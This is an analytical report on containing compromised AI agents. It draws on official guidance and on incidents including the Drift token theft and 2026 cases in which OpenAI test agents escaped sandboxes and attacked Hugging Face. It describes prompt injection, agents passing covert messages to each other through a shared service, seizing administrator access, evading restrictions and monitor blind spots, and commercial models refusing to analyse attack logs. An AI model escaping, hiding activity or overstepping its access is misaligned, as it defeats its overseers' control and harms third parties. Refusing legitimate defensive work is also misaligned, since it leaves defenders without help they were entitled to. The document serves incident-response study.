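An AI agent depends less on live contact with the attacker than most malicious software does, because once it has read the planted instructions, it can plan and carry out the remaining steps itself. It may also have given work to outside services that will finish it after the agent's machine goes offline. An attacker who has copied a key can use it from any computer.

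NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621), published on 2 November 2026, summarises a May workshop that more than 400 people attended. According to ExecutiveGov, participants discussed how isolating a single host may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can have access to several tools and connected services. The report identifies two areas that need more attention. One is revoking credentials, and the other is "authorization-scoped containment", which means setting the boundary around what an agent may do instead of around the computer it runs on.

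For the customer-service agent, such a boundary would cover its rights to issue refunds, read accounts, write to memory and give tasks to other agents. The company would withdraw these rights at the payment service, the account database, the memory store and the orchestrator. Withdrawing them takes longer than unplugging one machine unless the company has prepared a single command to do it. It fails if the agents share a key, because their requests to the payment service then can't be told apart.

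The workshop report collects views and plans but does not test how well this kind of containment works. MeriTalk quotes its conclusion that response procedures written for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI. Participants also pointed out that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and accounts may not detect a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Operators might therefore isolate the machine where the damage appeared and miss the component where the attack began.

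### How much to stop

Shutting down a shared component protects every agent that depends on it but also stops every service those agents provide. This is why Japan's AI Safety Institute warns against "excessive system-wide suspension". In conventional systems, responders could isolate a server, a program or an account because those parts stayed fairly constant. An AI system combines models, data and outside services in ways that change while it runs, so responders have a harder time choosing what to stop.

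The institute wants operators to act on the smallest unit that will work, for example by cutting off one outside service or replacing one model. It also recommends a separate control channel with higher privileges that keeps working when the AI system misbehaves. In one of its invented scenarios, a planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and orders a shipment at night. In the bad version, staff notice only after the goods have left, the investigation stalls and the company goes back to manual work. In the good version, an automatic control blocks that one order and the rest of the warehouse keeps running.

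The good version relies on a second AI system that analyses the logs and identifies the cause. The institute gives no evidence that existing systems can do this reliably. If the second system shares a model with the planning agent, the hidden instructions might mislead it as well.

A rough calculation shows why partial measures are usually better. Suppose the company has already switched off the customer-service agent and must decide what to do about the payments and reporting agents, each of which provides service worth 4 units an hour. Stopping both loses 8 units an hour and prevents an expected loss of 30β, so it is worthwhile if β is above about 27 percent. Suppose the company can instead make both agents read-only for their riskiest functions. This loses 2 units of service an hour and prevents 80 percent of the misuse.

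The restriction is worthwhile once β exceeds about 8 percent. Its total expected loss is 2 + 6β units an hour, less than the 8 units for a full stop unless the company is certain that the shared component is at fault. If a single misuse could do irreparable damage, the remaining 20 percent matters more, and a full stop may be right at a much lower β.

The six agencies take a similar view in their joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They end by advising organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They recommend ways to return an agent to a version known to behave well, default settings that make an uncertain agent stop and ask a person, and designs that keep part of a service running when another part fails. They also advise using agents only for low-risk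 tasks that involve no sensitive information, which would rule out the payments agent in the running example.

A wrong decision does less harm when the company can reverse it. If it can restore a memory store or a prompt in ten minutes, it can shut one down on weak evidence and bring it back if the suspicion proves false. The guidance also calls for human approval before an agent takes actions where an error would do serious harm, such as system resets. Operators who rely on rapid automatic resets would need to approve the conditions for them before an attack.

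Lifting the restrictions too early wastes the effort of imposing them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that relaxing containment before the threat is gone restores the earlier conditions. He writes about catastrophes in which governments might shut down data centres or power grids, and his framework has not been tried in practice, but the point still applies to a company that reconnects a clean agent to a poisoned store. He also argues that decision makers will order a shutdown more readily if they know that its side effects are manageable. In the running example, a tested second model and a spare credential service would make them manageable.

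A company may also be unable to shut the component down. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and from open networks with no central authority. A company can act on the whole system only if it governs that system alone. Otherwise, it can disconnect its own agents from a compromised tool or marketplace, but it has to wait for the owner to make the repair, and other organisations' agents may stay connected in the meantime.

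Even a single agent may depend on many suppliers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 30 experts who met in March 2026. It notes that another organisation may hold the logs needed to investigate such an agent. The experts recommend analysing, before deployment, how one agent's failure could trigger failures in the agents that depend on it.

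Such an analysis would give operators a first estimate of β for each component. Participants in the NIST workshop likewise stressed the need to record every deployed model, data source, agent, identity and outside dependency. According to ExecutiveGov, they also wanted contracts to cover incident notification, audit rights and the provision of evidence. If the model's supplier takes two days to say whether other customers have seen the same attack, the company has to choose between the agent and the shared component using only its own evidence.

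## What operators did in real incidents

In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chat agent run by Salesloft. Hundreds of other companies then had to decide what to do about a compromised agent they didn't run.

### The Drift token theft

No one acted on the first break-in at Salesloft until months after it happened. Attackers had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June, according to Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025), in *Salesloft says Drift customer data thefts linked to March GitHub account hack*. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. TechTarget's *News brief Salesloft Drift breach update and timeline* dates the theft of customer data to 8–18 August. According to UpGuard, the attackers looked around the systems of Cloudflare, an internet services company, on 9 and 13 August and copied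 the data on 17 August. Revoking Cloudflare's tokens within a week of 9 August would have prevented that loss.

Salesloft and Salesforce first revoked all active tokens linking Drift to Salesforce. This closed the route they knew about, but customers lost one of Drift's connections. On 26 August, Salesloft and Google's threat researchers made the theft public.

Two days later, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) widened their warning in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They reported that the attackers also held tokens for Drift's email integration and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google revoked the affected tokens and stopped Drift from connecting to Workspace, its email and office service, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce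 Integrations*. The same day, Salesloft brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, according to Hackread's *Salesloft Drift Breach Traced to GitHub Compromise and Stolen OAuth Tokens*.

Salesloft left Drift running for about five more days. On 2 September it announced that it would soon take the whole agent offline because this was "the fastest path forward" to a full review (quoted in The Hacker News, *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline After OAuth Token Theft Hits Hundreds of Organizations*, 2025). Customers lost the chatbots on their websites.

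The investigators isolated Drift's infrastructure, application and code, and replaced its credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* adds that they replaced credentials in Salesloft's other systems, searched those systems for intruders and verified that the systems were separate from Drift's. Salesloft then restored an integration for its main application, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*.

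Google controlled one end of the connection between Drift and Workspace, so it could cut Drift off without waiting for Salesloft, but only Salesloft could secure the token store. The discovery of a second kind of stolen token was strong evidence that the whole store was exposed. Under the break-even rule for shared components, 28 August was therefore the time to revoke every token in the store or shut Drift down.

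The five days may have done no harm, since the known thefts had ended by 18 August, according to the dates TechTarget and UpGuard give. But Salesloft could not have counted on that. Because those thefts had already ended, the main benefits of the shutdown were to shut out anyone still inside and to let investigators work on a system that customers were no longer using.

Customers had to check for themselves whether the attackers had reached them. Elastic (2025), a software company that used Drift, had received no notice that it was affected, but started its own investigation after the public disclosure. It found that its Salesforce records were untouched but one email account had been exposed, which a check of Salesforce alone would have missed. BeyondMachines (2025) puts the number of compromised organisations at more than 700, so a few hours of checking at each would add up to thousands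 of hours of work, nearly all of it outside Salesloft.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from a test, but Hugging Face did not know this when it responded.

The company's technical report, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent the first part of that time taking over other parties' systems to attack from. They were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Most of their actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but defenders still had to work out which had succeeded.

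Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a system using language models to sort security alerts found the compromise. The detection came late. Several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody had prioritized them highly enough or connected them, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the technical report. The agents took 7,677 of their actions on Saturday 11 July, their busiest day. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company evidently had enough monitoring, but people paid too little attention to the alerts.

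On 13 July the security team cut the agents' network access, and the recorded actions stopped that afternoon. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the agents had rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a single path, which is a good reason to cut off all their access at once. Hugging Face then closed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, replaced the affected credentials, and rebuilt the compromised machines without trying to regain control of them while they were running. The disclosure doesn't mention a shutdown of the public platform, so the company seems to have contained the attack without stopping its main service.

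Rebuilding the machines would not have been enough, because the agents had also stolen credentials. One of these gave them administrator rights over several internal clusters, or groups of machines, because of an old configuration mistake. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and analysts found the rest after decoding the agents' messages. Replacing only the secrets from that first search would have left most of the stolen ones working. Hugging Face also began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

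The analysis nearly stalled when the commercial language models that Hugging Face's staff first tried refused to read the logs, because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. The company says that the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and that no stolen credentials left its systems. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident.

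The damage was modest given how far the intrusion reached. The agents opened five datasets containing answers to cybersecurity challenges and read an internal database without changing it. They had gained permission to alter the company's code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. The disclosure gives no figure for staff hours or lost service.

Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, three days after ending it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its agents had used. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this was how OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. OpenAI began its own containment that day, a week after Hugging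 Face had stopped the attack. A victim that waits for the source of an attack to identify itself before revoking credentials may wait too long.

### OpenAI's repair three days before the escape

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. It was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep programs away from other systems. The sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that were supposed to work alone had begun using this service to leave each other messages.

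On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to one of the tests and saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service, and responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it.

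On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days it blocked the known weaknesses and removed the shared credential from new work. Testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents got out to the internet through a different weakness in the same kind of service, and within three days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

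This quick reset of a shared component interrupted the tests for only about two days. It failed because it dealt with what the agents had used but left them free to try again, with the same kind of task and more experience. OpenAI wiped the messages only as a side effect of rebuilding the service. Responders had identified the message system on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

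Stopping the tests for longer would have given staff time to ask why the agents kept attacking the service. It might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI would also have had to discover the second weakness. But the tests served no outside customers, so the loss would have been small compared with what followed. After the attack, OpenAI paused a much wider range of work in its research clusters, and it says the security improvements it had to make caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

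### Restoring a model under closer monitoring

Two other OpenAI decisions in 2026 help compare narrow shutdowns with wide ones. In both, OpenAI's own agents caused the harm and no outsider was trying to take over a subsystem, so OpenAI did not have to consider whether an alarm was a diversion or whether an attacker wanted it to shut something down. It also controlled the agents and most of the evidence. An operator under attack has a harder problem, but it loses the same work when it stops the same agents.

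OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff tried out a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it was supposed to post its results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub.

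OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole task, because individually acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a single session and alert the user, who inspects the work and lets it continue if the alarm was false.

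Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access some weeks before publishing its account on 20 July, and reported no serious evasion in that time.

Pausing a single session disrupts so little that a monitor can do it on weak evidence. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt users less. The company in the running example could likewise pause one of its customer-service agent's conversations about a refund while the others continued. It would need staff to inspect the paused conversations, and an attacker could trigger false alarms to waste their time.

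The evidence that the safeguards worked is thin. OpenAI does not say how many replays it ran or what share of bad actions was caught, and a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour. One action it rated low in severity was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on that machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI published its reassuring account on the day it learned that other agents of its own had attacked Hugging Face, in tests that had neither its production safeguards nor the close monitoring it used elsewhere.

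### The pause of September 2026

The second decision was much wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

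The first run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had set a target of issuing alerts within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Taking five times that long to act on an alert limits the benefit of issuing it quickly. On their busiest day, the agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 320 actions an hour, so a similar group could have taken about 800 more in two and a half hours.

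OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, a figure that counts from the day of the incident. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. If the wider pause began then, it lasted about six days, and the company's other training had continued for five days after the gap came to light.

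During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration. Some of these let agents leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed them before it resumed, and reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

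These findings are good evidence that stopping only the affected run would not have been enough, since other agents could have used the same weaknesses. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI had to stop everything, because it could have searched for the flaws while some training continued. The only benefit of the pause was therefore to prevent the harm that agents would have done during the search. OpenAI has published no estimate of that harm, and the accounts of the September pause include no estimate of the value of the lost work.

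OpenAI's one permanent decision was to abandon training the model that had got onto the internet, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. It gave up whatever it had invested in that run, but could still resume all the others.

### Incident reports as evidence

None of these incidents has a comparison case, so nobody can know how August 2025 would have gone with Drift offline from the first day, or whether Hugging Face could have contained the agents by isolating a few machines. An attack that ended after a response did not necessarily end because of it, as the Drift dates illustrate. Operators whose response failed may still have made the best choice given what they knew.

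The operators also chose what to publish. When Salesloft released its main findings, it did not explain how the attackers had got into its GitHub account, and CyberScoop noted that it was still withholding key details. Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had said that its assessment was unfinished, but anyone who judged its response from the first disclosure would have underestimated the attack.

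Outside reviews fill only some of the gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' behaviour during the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not pay them for this review, which, according to Redwood Research, did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. In a separate review, the two organisations found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

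Attacks that nobody notices can't be reported, and an operator who revokes a stolen key within ten minutes has little to announce. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent late responses and omit the worst failures of detection. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, and any that contained it without announcing it would have useful evidence about fast responses.

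The cases are most useful for testing claims that something cannot happen, because one reliable counterexample disproves such a claim. Hugging Face removed an attacker it could not identify, and Google cut its connection to Drift before Drift's owner shut the agent down. OpenAI repaired a shared service and lost control of its agents again within three days. Establishing how often a narrow repair holds, or how much a wide shutdown saves, would require many more incidents, with records of the staff hours used, the service lost and the options operators rejected.
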